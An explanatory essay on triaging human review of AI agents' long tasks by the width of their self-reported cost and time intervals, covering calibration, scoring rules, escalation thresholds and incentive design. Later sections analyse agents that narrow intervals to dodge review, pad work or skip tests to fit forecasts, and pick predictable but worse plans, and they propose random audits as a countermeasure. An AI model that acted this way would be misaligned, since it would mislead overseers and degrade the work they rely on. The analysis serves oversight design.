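# Using interval estimates from AI agents to decide which long tasks people review

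## Interval estimates and the problem of scarce reviewers

An interval estimate is a range that should contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability, such as "40 to 150 minutes, with 90% probability". AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, can give such ranges for the cost and duration of their own tasks and the number of defects in the results. A team that runs more agents than it can supervise might use these ranges to decide which tasks people should review, on the theory that a wide range marks a task the agent understands poorly. No published experiment has assigned human review this way, so the evidence for the method comes from studies that each test a part of it.

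### Twenty migrations and one engineer

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to move each of its twenty internal services from an old web framework to a new one. Before starting on the billing service, the agent states three 90% intervals: it expects to use 2 to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes, which providers charge for), take 40 to 150 minutes, and leave 0 to 6 defects in the finished code. It gives similar ranges for the other nineteen services. One engineer has time to check four of the results properly that day.

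Agents already do this kind of work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles framework migrations, dead-code removal and similar jobs. It was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final output. Each run consists of turns, and *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a turn into three parts: the model receives an observation (such as a file or a test result), writes out some reasoning, and takes an action. In that paper, runs on a set of real GitHub issues averaged 12 turns with one model and 63 with another.

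An AI agent's run can replace many hours of human work. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to do it. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on software tasks of roughly 12 hours. The 95% interval for that figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test suite has few very long tasks. By November, METR's evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting further gains in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and said the gains had become harder to measure. If checking a 12-hour task takes a tenth as long as doing it, checking twenty of them takes 24 hours.

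The volume of code is also growing faster than the time available to read it. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the lines in each change more than doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, but records of what reviewers do also suggest that review is not keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI repositories had dropped by about half since early 2024. Human reviewers looked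 at about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from the most heavily automated contributors.

Agents partly make up for the shortage of human reviewers by reviewing one another's work. Among 33,596 agent-written proposals in popular repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 7,625 that only agents had reviewed and 1,316 that only humans had, though these counts may miss maintainers who read a change without commenting. Human review of AI-written code also seems to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

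*Review capacity* is the reviewer time available for a batch of tasks, here four checks. *Escalation* means handing a task or decision from the agent to a human or a stronger model, and the *trigger* is the rule for deciding from an estimate whether to escalate. For the twenty migrations, the simplest trigger would be to check the four with the widest intervals.

### Intervals, coverage and width

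If the agent did the billing migration again, it would take a different amount of time, because the model generates its words partly at random and would follow another route. Over 100 repeats, the 5% *quantile* of the running time is the value that 5 of them fall below, and the 95% quantile is the value that 95 fall below. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. So if five repeats finish in under 40 minutes and five take more than 150, the correct 90% interval is 40 to 150 minutes. The 90% is the *nominal level*, the intended probability that the interval contains the true value.

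The company sees only one run per service, and one result can hardly show that an interval is wrong, but 20 results can show that the intervals are wrong as a group. *Coverage* (some studies call it the hit rate) is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so if 14 of the 20 running times fall inside their intervals, coverage is 70%. *Calibration* is the agreement between nominal level and coverage over many estimates. If the runs are independent, a perfectly calibrated agent giving 90% intervals would get 14 or fewer out of 20 only about once in a hundred such batches, so the engineer can conclude that these intervals are too narrow, which is the usual fault. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, and the best model reached 79.1% coverage.

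The *width* of an interval is the distance between its bounds, but the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bounds works better for quantities that differ greatly in size. The billing interval of 2 to 5 million tokens is 3 million wide, while an interval of 20,000 to 50,000 tokens for a tiny service is 30,000 wide. In both, the upper bound is 2.5 times the lower, so the logarithmic width is 0.92. An engineer who sorts by plain width will mostly pick out the big tasks.

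*Error ranking* is how well an interval's width predicts the size of its error, measured from the interval's midpoint to the true value. One way to measure it is to compare every pair of runs and count how often the run with the wider interval also has the larger error. For example, if three runs have widths of 10, 30 and 80 minutes and errors of 5, 40 and 25 minutes, the wider interval has the larger error in two of the three pairs, or 67%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

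### Good calibration can be useless for triage

Two hypothetical forecasters give identical midpoints for the running times of ten of the runs. The first always adds and subtracts 60 minutes. The second varies the margin but keeps it too small.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (minutes) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 35 | 50 | 90 |
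| Constant margin | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Varying margin | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The constant margin covers nine runs out of ten, which matches the nominal level, but the engineer can't use it to choose which runs to check. Three runs picked at random would contain 30% of the total error on average. The varying margin covers only runs 1 and 2, or 20%, but its three widest intervals belong to the three worst estimates, which contain 65% of the total error. Its low coverage is easy to fix, because multiplying every margin by 1.9 raises coverage to 90% and keeps the margins in the same order. Rescaling the constant margin would still give every run the same margin, so it can't be used to rank them.

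Training can produce constant intervals. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on a box-pushing puzzle, using target intervals with a fixed width of 1,000 tokens. Coverage rose above 90%, but the intervals' midpoints were off by 170% of the true remaining cost.

Overall coverage can hide errors that cancel. If ten narrow intervals cover 8 outcomes and ten wide ones cover all 10, the average coverage is 90%. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) define a stricter standard that is closer to what triage needs. An interval is auto-calibrated when its bounds are the right quantiles for the cases in which the forecaster gives that interval. If a forecaster meets this standard and its widths vary, the wide intervals mark the less predictable cases. A forecaster that always gives the same interval can also meet the standard, but its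 widths can't be used to sort tasks.

### Scoring an interval

Coverage alone rewards absurdly wide ranges. The usual remedy is the *interval score*, a penalty equal to the width plus a charge for each miss. For an interval from l to u, a true value y, and a nominal level of 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − y) + (2/α) × max(0, y − u)

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each minute outside the interval adds a penalty of 20. Suppose the billing migration takes 165 minutes. The stated interval of 40 to 150 scores 110 for its width plus 20 × 15 = 300 for the miss, for a total of 410. A more cautious interval of 30 to 210 scores 180. If the run had taken 100 minutes, the scores would have been 110 and 180, so the narrower interval would have scored better.

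The penalty of 20 gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Raising the upper bound by a minute always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 20 if the true value lies above the bound. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an overrun is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper bound is the 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the 5% quantile.

Each bound can also have its own score. The *quantile loss*, or pinball loss, for a stated quantile q at level τ is:

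quantile loss = τ × max(0, y − q) + (1 − τ) × max(0, q − y)

For the interval of 40 to 150 and a true value of 165, the quantile loss is 0.05 × 125 = 6.25 for the lower bound (τ = 0.05) and 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 for the upper bound (τ = 0.95). Multiplying their sum, 20.5, by 2/α = 20 gives 410 again. The interval score is always the sum of the two quantile losses times 2/α.

For quantities on very different scales, Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms so that the largest numbers do not dominate the average. Defect counts need a different method because they can be zero, and zero has no logarithm. A defect count also cannot fall below an interval that starts at 0, so in practice such an interval works as an upper limit.

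Intervals can score well even if their widths don't show which estimates are likely to have larger errors. Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into the inherent uncertainty of the outcomes, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for miscalibration. In one of their simulations, a forecaster who always gave the same interval, 4.65 units wide, scored 5.92, while an ideal forecaster who knew the centre of each case scored 4.23 (lower is better). The noise was equal in every case, so the ideal forecaster's intervals were all 3.29 units wide. Its whole advantage came from where it placed them, and sorting by width could not have identified the cases with larger errors. Anyone who wants to use width to trigger a review therefore has to test directly whether wider intervals go with larger errors.

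### Cost, surprise and bad output

It is easy to confuse how many tokens a task will use, how wrong that estimate will be, and how likely the output is to be bad. Among the twenty migrations, the payroll service might have hundreds of near-identical pages. The agent predicts 38 to 42 million tokens, uses 40 million and produces sound code, so the run is large but the estimate is accurate. For the reporting service, it predicts 300,000 to 500,000 tokens and uses 2 million because a test server keeps failing, but the code is again sound. For the login service, it predicts 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and uses 55,000, but the code leaves out a permission check. Only the login service needs the engineer's review, and the engineer couldn't tell that from its token interval.

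Some systems directly predict the chance of bad output. Meta's Diff Risk Score uses machine learning to predict how likely a code change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and Adams and colleagues describe how Meta uses it to decide which changes can skip human review. It doesn't estimate cost or indicate how far off an estimate might be. A model that is better at a task can also be worse at estimating its cost. On a document-search task, Lin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its intervals contained the true remaining cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

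### The two links

Using interval width to decide which runs people review therefore works only if two conditions hold. First, wider intervals must go with larger estimation errors. Second, the runs with badly wrong estimates must be ones where a person's review improves the result. Decision theory can be used to work out how strong these relationships must be and how to account for the reviewer time each check takes.

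The first link has some support. All the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested gave relatively wider intervals where their midpoints were further off, though the strength of this pattern varied a good deal. But the questions were about news events, not the models' own work. The analysis also divides both width and error by the true value. A small true value inflates both, which can create part of the pattern by itself.

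For tokens and minutes, a team can check the first link from its existing logs. Defects are harder, because nobody knows how wrong the estimate was until someone inspects the code. An engineer who inspects only the runs with the widest intervals never learns how many defects the other runs contained, so some of the four daily checks would have to go to runs that looked safe. However, a defect interval is more closely tied to the second link than a token interval is, because a reviewer can fix a defect the agent didn't expect, while unexpected token use may come from something a reviewer can't fix, such as a failing test server.

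Separate evidence for each link would not prove the proposal. Suppose interval width correlates at 0.5 with estimation error, which correlates at 0.5 with the amount of work a reviewer could improve. If width matters only through estimation error, its correlation with improvable work is 0.25. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It could be negative if agents gave wide ranges for tasks that depend on slow or unreliable servers and narrow ranges for code they had misread.

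## Theory: when a wide interval is a reason to review

### The value of a review

Reviewing a run makes sense if it prevents more harm than the reviewer's time costs. The expected saving depends on p, the chance that the run has a serious problem; L, the cost of that problem if nobody intervenes; and a, the share of that cost a reviewer would avert:

value of review = p × L × a

Suppose the company makes these estimates for three of its twenty migrations:

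| Service | p | L | a | Value | Minutes to review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 20% | $10,000 | 70% | $1,400 | 140 | $10 |
| Login | 5% | $40,000 | 60% | $1,200 | 60 | $20 |
| Reporting | 30% | $2,000 | 80% | $480 | 30 | $16 |

An engineer with 140 minutes could spend them all checking payroll and save an expected $1,400. Checking login and reporting instead would save an expected $1,680 in 90 minutes and leave 50 minutes for something else. When review time is limited, the engineer should therefore sort the runs by value per minute and work down the list until the next check doesn't fit, even if that leaves a few minutes unused. The value per minute of the last run checked is roughly what more reviewer time would be worth. If that is $8 and an engineer costs $2 a minute, the company should find a second reviewer.

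Interval width does not appear in the formula, so it can help only if it carries information about p, L or a. Most arguments for using it depend on the assumption that a wide interval means a high p.

### Chow's rule and selective regression

The review rule extends an older result about classifiers that may decline to answer. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold that depends on the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold of the same form for a language model that can act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. If the model acts, the expected cost is p × L, where p is now the chance that the prediction is wrong. If it escalates, the cost is a fixed amount of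 labour, c. It should therefore escalate when p × L is greater than c, which is when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that overestimates this chance by 10 percentage points will escalate only when the true chance is below 65%, so it will wrongly act on everything between 65% and 75%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer averts only half the harm, the condition becomes p × L × 0.5 > c, and the threshold falls to 50%.

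For a quantity such as running time, there is no single chance of being right. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, solve the problem for numerical predictions, known as selective regression. The loss is the squared error if the predictor answers and a fixed λ if it declines. The best answer is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, and its expected squared error is the *conditional variance*, the variance of outcomes among those cases. The predictor should therefore decline whenever the conditional variance is above λ. If it may decline only a fixed share of cases, such as a fifth, it should decline those with the highest variance. For yes-or-no outcomes with probability f, the variance is f × (1 − f), which is highest at 50%, so the rule gives the same decisions as Chow's.

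The best theoretical argument for using interval width is that declining to predict in regression requires an estimate of the conditional variance, as *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) points out, and a stated interval is an easy way to get one. If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval is always 3.29 standard deviations wide, so sorting by width gives the same order as sorting by variance. Dombry and Zaoui extend the rule to forecasts of a whole distribution and decline when a different measure of spread is too high. For normal distributions, that measure is also proportional to the standard deviation, so the order stays the same.

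But selective regression minimises forecast error, while the company wants to prevent bad migrations. In *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), a human handles each declined case at a fixed cost, which replaces the prediction error in the total loss. An engineer who reviews a migration checks the code rather than improving the forecast of its running time, so the forecast error matters only if it is a sign of a problem in the code.

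The fixed cost also leaves out how accurate the human is. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) allows a more realistic cost for each expert, consisting of a charge for the expert's errors plus a fee. In regression terms, a case is worth passing to a person when the model's expected squared error exceeds the person's by more than the fee. A case that is equally unpredictable for both should stay with the model, however wide the model's interval is.

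### When width gives the right list

Suppose each migration must fit in a 90-minute maintenance window. If it runs over, the service stays offline and customers notice. An engineer who looks at the plan beforehand can split the job or book a longer window. The serious problem is now a running time above 90 minutes, and we can calculate its probability directly from the interval.

Running times are often roughly *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. A lognormal time is never negative and has a longer tail on the high side. If its median is m and the standard deviation of its logarithm is σ, the chance of passing a limit T is:

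P(time > T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The logarithmic width of a 90% interval is 3.29σ. If all twenty runs have the same median and it is below the limit, a wider interval means a higher chance of running over. If the runs also have the same cost of failure, share averted and review time, sorting them by width puts them in order of review value.

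The list changes when the medians differ. The catalogue service has an interval of 5 to 60 minutes, which is very wide in relative terms, but its chance of passing 90 minutes is only 1.5%. The archive service has the narrowest interval of the batch, 95 to 110 minutes, and will almost certainly miss the window. An engineer who sorts by width would check the catalogue service and let the archive service fail.

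When the median is above the limit, the relationship reverses, and a wider interval means a lower risk of an overrun. Widening the archive interval to 51–205 minutes keeps the median at about 102 but lowers the chance of an overrun from 99.8% to 62%, because more of the possible times fall inside the window.

### Four triggers

The inventory service has a 90% interval of 20 to 80 minutes. For a lognormal distribution, the median is the geometric mean of the bounds, √(20 × 80) = 40 minutes. The standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is σ = ln(80/20)/3.29 = 1.386/3.29 = 0.421. The 90-minute limit is ln(90/40) = 0.811 above the median on that scale, or 1.92 standard deviations, which leaves a 2.7% chance of running over.

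That answer depends on the interval having 90% coverage. If the agent's 90% intervals contain only 60% of the outcomes, and the misses fall equally on both sides, then 20 and 80 are the 20% and 80% quantiles. These are 1.68 standard deviations apart, so σ is 0.824 and the limit is 0.98 standard deviations above the median. The chance of running over is then about 16%, six times the original figure.

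Repeating the calculation for five services, assuming the intervals are accurate, shows how much the choice of trigger matters. The last column compares each interval's midpoint (its geometric mean) with the midpoint of an earlier estimate for the same run.

| Service | Interval (minutes) | Upper ÷ lower bound | Chance of passing 90 minutes | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 5 to 60 | 12.0 | 1.5% | none |
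| Inventory | 20 to 80 | 4.0 | 2.7% | none |
| Shipping | 40 to 130 | 3.3 | 27% | none |
| Search | 40 to 70 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 3.7 times higher |
| Archive | 95 to 110 | 1.2 | 99.8% | none |

If a reviewer has time to check only one task, a trigger based on interval width selects the catalogue task. A trigger based on the upper bound selects the shipping task, one based on the chance of passing the limit selects the archive task, and one based on jumps selects the search task.

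Choosing which runs to review by the width of their intervals requires no limit for what counts as a bad value and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. This method suits cases where nobody can say what a bad value would be and the runs are otherwise similar.

**The upper bound** works better as a yes-or-no test than as a ranking. If it is an accurate 95% quantile, it lies above the limit exactly when the chance of passing the limit exceeds 5%. Flagging every run with an upper bound over 90 minutes therefore applies a 5% threshold without lognormal arithmetic, and here it correctly flags shipping and archive. Ranking by upper bound puts shipping first, although archive is far more likely to run over.

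**The chance of passing a limit** is the closest of the four to the p in the review rule, and it is the right choice when the harm comes from exceeding a known limit, such as a budget or a deadline. It needs a meaningful limit, which is easier to find for minutes and dollars than for defects, because one missing permission check in the login service may be worse than ten misaligned buttons.

**A jump between successive estimates** can reveal a problem that neither interval shows alone. For the search service, the agent first gave an interval of 10 to 20 minutes, then changed it to 40 to 70 partway through the run. The new midpoint is more than six standard deviations above the old one on the logarithmic scale. A well-calibrated forecaster would almost never make such a revision, so the agent has probably found something it had badly misunderstood. This is a reason to look at the run even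 though it should still fit the window. However, the warning comes only after the run has started, and it doesn't come at all if the agent never notices its mistake.

### What recalibration can and can't change

The earlier rescaling of the varying margins corrected their coverage but left their order unchanged. Adding the same number of minutes to every width also keeps the order, so a trigger that checks the four widest intervals picks the same four after either correction.

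Stretching every interval by the same factor on the logarithmic scale also preserves the order of the runs' chances of passing their limits, because it divides each run's distance from its limit, in standard deviations, by the same number. But the chances change by different proportions, which matters when the costs of failure differ. If the 90% intervals actually cover only 60% of outcomes, correcting them raises the inventory service's chance of running over from 2.7% to 16%, and the shipping service's from 27% to 38%. Suppose an overrun costs five times as much for inventory as for shipping. Shipping then has about twice the expected loss of inventory before the correction, and inventory has about twice that of shipping after it. Sorting runs by value therefore requires calibrated intervals, although sorting them by width does not.

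### How far a weak correlation goes

We can work out how strong the first link, between wider intervals and larger errors, has to be by assuming that width and error follow a *bivariate normal* distribution after suitable rescaling. In this distribution, each variable is normal and a single correlation describes how they vary together.

*Rank correlation* measures how well the order of the widths matches the order of the errors, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the bivariate normal model, a rank correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 2 × sin(π × 0.3 / 6) = 0.313. A run in the widest fifth then has a 34% chance of also being in the worst fifth by error, against 20% for a run picked at random. The engineer with four checks for twenty migrations would find roughly 1.3 of the four worst estimates on average, compared with 0.8 from random checks. At a rank correlation of 0.6,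 the 34% chance rises to 51%.

Measured correlations between interval width and estimation error vary between models and types of question, so a team would need to measure its own. It would also need the correlation between estimation error and improvable work. If that is again 0.5, and width matters only through estimation error, the correlation between width and improvable work is 0.313 × 0.5 = 0.16. Reviewing the widest fifth would then find 26% of the runs where review helps most. In a batch of twenty, that is about one such run, barely more than the 0.8 that random checks would find.

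Interval width can be useful even if it improves the choice of runs to review only slightly, because reading an interval takes almost no effort. This justifies using width to break ties between similar runs, but not trusting it over a direct estimate of the chance of bad output.

Counting how many of the worst cases a trigger finds also gives every mistake the same weight. Denis and colleagues show that in selective regression, the loss from wrongly answering or declining a case is the distance between its true variance and the threshold. Reviewing the fifth-riskiest run instead of the fourth therefore does little harm if their risks are similar. Missing the riskiest run does a lot of harm, so the company should check both how the trigger performs on average and whether it finds the extreme cases.

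### Uncertainty a reviewer can remove

Two runs can have the same interval for different reasons. Suppose the instructions for one migration do not say whether to include the administration pages. The job takes about 30 minutes without them and about 90 with them, and the agent assigns equal probability to each reading. In either case, the time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The correct 90% interval is 17 to 103 minutes.

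Another migration has perfectly clear instructions but depends on an unreliable test server. Its running time is normally distributed with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 26 minutes, so its 90% interval is also 17 to 103 minutes.

For the first migration, a product manager can answer the question about the administration pages in a minute. The interval then shrinks to either 14 to 46 or 74 to 106 minutes, and the agent no longer risks building the wrong thing. For the second migration, reading the instructions or the plan will not change the interval. In the review rule, a is high for the first migration and close to zero for the second, whereas ranking by width would give both the same priority.

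Researchers usually call the two kinds of uncertainty reducible and irreducible, or epistemic and aleatoric. Dombry and Zaoui split a forecast's expected penalty into the inherent spread of the outcomes and the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. The inherent spread is what remains given the information available to the forecaster, so the boundary between the two kinds depends on what information the forecaster has. The ambiguity about the administration pages is inherent for an agent that can't ask about it, but an agent that can ask can resolve it.

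In selective regression, the optimal rule declines to predict the cases with the most inherent spread, including spread from chance that no human can predict either. This makes sense when declining replaces the error with a fixed penalty, as it would if a customer went without a forecast. It makes much less sense when the case goes to an engineer, whose review can't make the test server more reliable. The forecast can also be far from the true distribution when the interval is narrow. If the agent has confidently misread the instructions, a reviewer could help a great deal, but the interval's width doesn't indicate the mistake.

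Whether a wide interval justifies review also depends on when the review happens. Before the run, a reviewer can only address reducible uncertainty, such as unclear instructions or a poor plan. After the run, a reviewer can fix a defect whether it came from a misunderstanding or from chance in the model's choice of words. A wide interval for defects can therefore justify checking the finished code even if the uncertainty is due to chance. A check after the run is usually too late to reduce running time.

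A company can apply this distinction by asking the agent which missing fact would narrow its interval most. If a person can supply that fact, the wide interval is a reason to escalate. If the agent names the test server, the company should fix the server or book a longer window.

### Agents that gain from avoiding review

So far, we have assumed that the agent reports its uncertainty honestly. The interval score rewards honesty only if the score is all that matters to the forecaster, and an agent may have other incentives. For example, its developer might train it on the number of tasks it finishes without help, so that every review reduces its reward.

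Let B be the reward that a review costs the agent, measured in points of interval score. The agent gains by stating a narrower interval than it believes if:

(chance of review if honest − chance of review if narrow) × B > expected score if narrow − expected score if honest

The right-hand side is positive because an honest interval has the lowest expected score. Suppose a run's length is normally distributed with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The honest 90% interval is 27 to 93 minutes, and its expected score is 82.5. If the company reviews every run with an interval wider than 40 minutes, the agent can avoid review by stating 40 to 80. This interval covers only 68% of the outcomes and has an expected score of 106.7. Lying therefore adds about 24 points to the agent's expected score, so the agent benefits from it whenever a review would be worse for the agent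 than those added points.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore honesty by adding a payment that offsets whatever the forecaster gains or loses from the decision. The total then behaves like an ordinary proper score, on which honest forecasts do best on average. For the agent, this means returning the B points it loses whenever someone reviews its run. A developer who controls the reward could achieve the same thing by not penalising reviews.

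Often the decision maker does not know exactly what the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier shows that honesty can't then be guaranteed, but a score with a steeper penalty for misreporting limits the possible distortion. The steepness matters most near the point where the decision changes, which in the example would be among intervals close to 40 minutes wide.

### Random checks on narrow intervals

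The company can also check some narrow intervals at random. If it reviews a share q of them, narrowing the interval lowers the chance of review by only 1 − q, and the agent gains by lying if (1 − q) × B > 24. If B is 100, the company would have to check 76% of the runs with narrow intervals to remove the incentive to lie, which would defeat the purpose of having a trigger.

Penalties greatly reduce the number of audits needed. Let F be how much larger a penalty an audited agent can expect if it has narrowed its interval than if it has been honest. Honesty is then the better choice for the agent if q × (B + F) is at least B − 24. With F at 400, the company needs to check only about 15% of the narrow runs, or two to three out of sixteen. That would still take more than half of the engineer's four daily checks. Setting F is also difficult, because the company would have to base the penalty on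 coverage over many runs.

Economists study this problem as *costly state verification*, in which one party knows a fact that the other must pay to confirm. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two people who agree to share the risk of an uncertain income that only one of them can see. That person would like to report a low income to pay less. If checks must follow a fixed rule, the best contract requires verification of every report below a cutoff and sets the same payment for every report above it. This resembles insurance with a deductible, where only people with large losses file claims and have them checked.

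Townsend then shows that random checks can do better. In his example there are two possible incomes, and the initial contract requires verification of every low report. Someone who falsely reports a low income loses everything when the check exposes them, so honesty is strictly better than lying. The contract can therefore require verification of slightly fewer low reports without making lying attractive, and both parties can share the savings.

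Under this theory, checks should go to the claims that a dishonest person would want to make. In Townsend's model those are reports of low income, but for an agent that wants to avoid review they are narrow intervals. A trigger that checks only wide intervals would miss such an agent and use all the review capacity on agents that have reported their uncertainty. That trigger works if the agent is honest. Random checks on narrow intervals would keep an agent honest if it had a reason not to be, and they also provide the data on safe-looking runs that a team needs to test the trigger.

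*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a case closer to the engineer's, with a fixed capacity to audit k of n agents. Each agent wants as large an allocation as possible, as firms do when a regulator hands out free emissions permits. In the best scheme, anyone who asks for less than a cutoff receives a basic amount without an audit. Everyone else enters a pool for random audits. An audited agent gets everything it asked for if it was honest and nothing if it lied. Agents in the pool who aren't audited get less than they asked for, so honest agents in the pool do better if they are audited.

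A company could copy this idea by treating a narrow interval as a request for more freedom. Code that passes a random check could go live immediately, and unchecked code from the same pool could go live in stages. An agent rewarded for fast releases would then have less reason to avoid reviewers. The analogy is imperfect because both models assume a check reveals the truth without error, while a code review can miss defects and does not reveal what interval the agent really believed.

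### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Interval scores also assume that the forecaster can't affect the result, but an agent controls much of what it forecasts. If it forecasts 40 to 150 minutes and finishes after 25, it misses the interval by 15 minutes and receives a 300-point penalty. It can avoid the penalty by waiting 15 minutes, as some agents have done by sleeping until their requested time was up. An agent approaching the upper bound can skip the last tests and stop. Both tactics improve coverage but make the work slower or worse.

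Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raise the same concern about prediction markets, because a company that lets its staff bet on whether a product will ship on time may give some of them a reason to sabotage it. They characterise the proper scores that do not reward such actions.

An agent can also make its forecasts more accurate by choosing a more predictable plan. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome for a client who follows the recommendation. Suppose the best action could lead to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a standard quadratic score, where higher is better, an expert who predicts honestly scores 1/m on average for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

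They prove that this problem has no complete solution. A score that never rewards bad recommendations can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about other features of its outcomes, such as the variance. Interval width measures spread, so the result applies directly to agents that plan their own work. If a migration could follow either a careful route with an uncertain running time or a crude one that always takes an hour, rewarding good intervals pushes the agent towards the crude one. The scores that do work in effect give the expert a share in the client's project. For an agent, this would mean rewarding it for the quality of the migration and accepting that it has no strict incentive to get the width right.

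A forecast can affect the outcome by changing what its readers do. If an agent predicts 5 to 12 defects and an engineer responds by fixing the code, the final count may be 1, and the forecast will look wrong even though the warning was useful. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing and so prevents the rise. Their remedy begins with *conditional forecasts*. The agent would give one interval for the number of defects if nobody reviews the code and another if somebody does. Both intervals can be correct as long as the forecast influences the result only through the decision to review.

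Even with conditional forecasts, an agent scored in the ordinary way can still steer the company towards whichever option is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues compare their own solutions with an earlier one by Chen and colleagues, which weights each result by the inverse of its probability. If a run with a wide interval has a one in ten chance of going unreviewed, its score counts ten times when that happens. On average, the agent's total score then doesn't depend on how its forecast changes the chance of review. This method requires some randomness in the decision, so random checks help here too. It does not stop an agent from padding its work, because padding affects the result directly, not through the decision to review.

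*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains why the incentive problem is so general. The paper calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is known. A slight misstatement of an honest forecast loses almost no accuracy, because the score is flat around its maximum. But if the misstatement also makes the outcome slightly more predictable, the resulting gain in score is proportional to the size of the misstatement. A forecaster can therefore nearly always score better by being at least slightly dishonest. In the paper's simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

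For yes-or-no forecasts, they show that a suitable score can make this distortion as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, but the stakes must then vary enormously between different probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small distortion. This modestly favors asking an agent how likely it is to take more than 90 minutes over asking it for a range. However, the proof concerns full probability distributions, and an interval reports only two quantiles. Also for yes-or-no forecasts, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

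Separating the forecaster from the worker is probably the most practical protection. If a second model states the interval and the agent doing the migration never sees it, the agent can't aim for the range, and the second model can't pad the work. The second model could still influence the company's decision to review, but Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that competition can remove the incentive to do so. If two models forecast the same run and each one's gain is the other's loss, making the run more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains from it.

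## Ways of asking a model for an interval

The prompts below, which can go to the agent or a second model, ask how long the billing migration will run and would follow a description of the task. They should make clear that the range is for this run, because a range for the average would not help the engineer decide which run to check. For example, a model might estimate that such migrations take 80 minutes on average, give or take 5, while a single run could take anything from 40 to 150.

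| Format | Numbers returned | Model calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bounds | 2 | 1, or 2 if asked separately | Text |
| Lower, median and upper | 3 | 1 | Text |
| Several quantiles | 5 or more | 1 | Text |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2 | 1 | Text |
| Probabilities over bins | 1 per bin | 1 | Text |
| Breakdown by stage | 2 per stage | 1 | Text |
| Repeated point estimates | 1 per call | About 20 | Text |
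| Token probabilities | 1 per possible token | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Hidden states | 1 per trained quantile | 1, after training | Internal activations |

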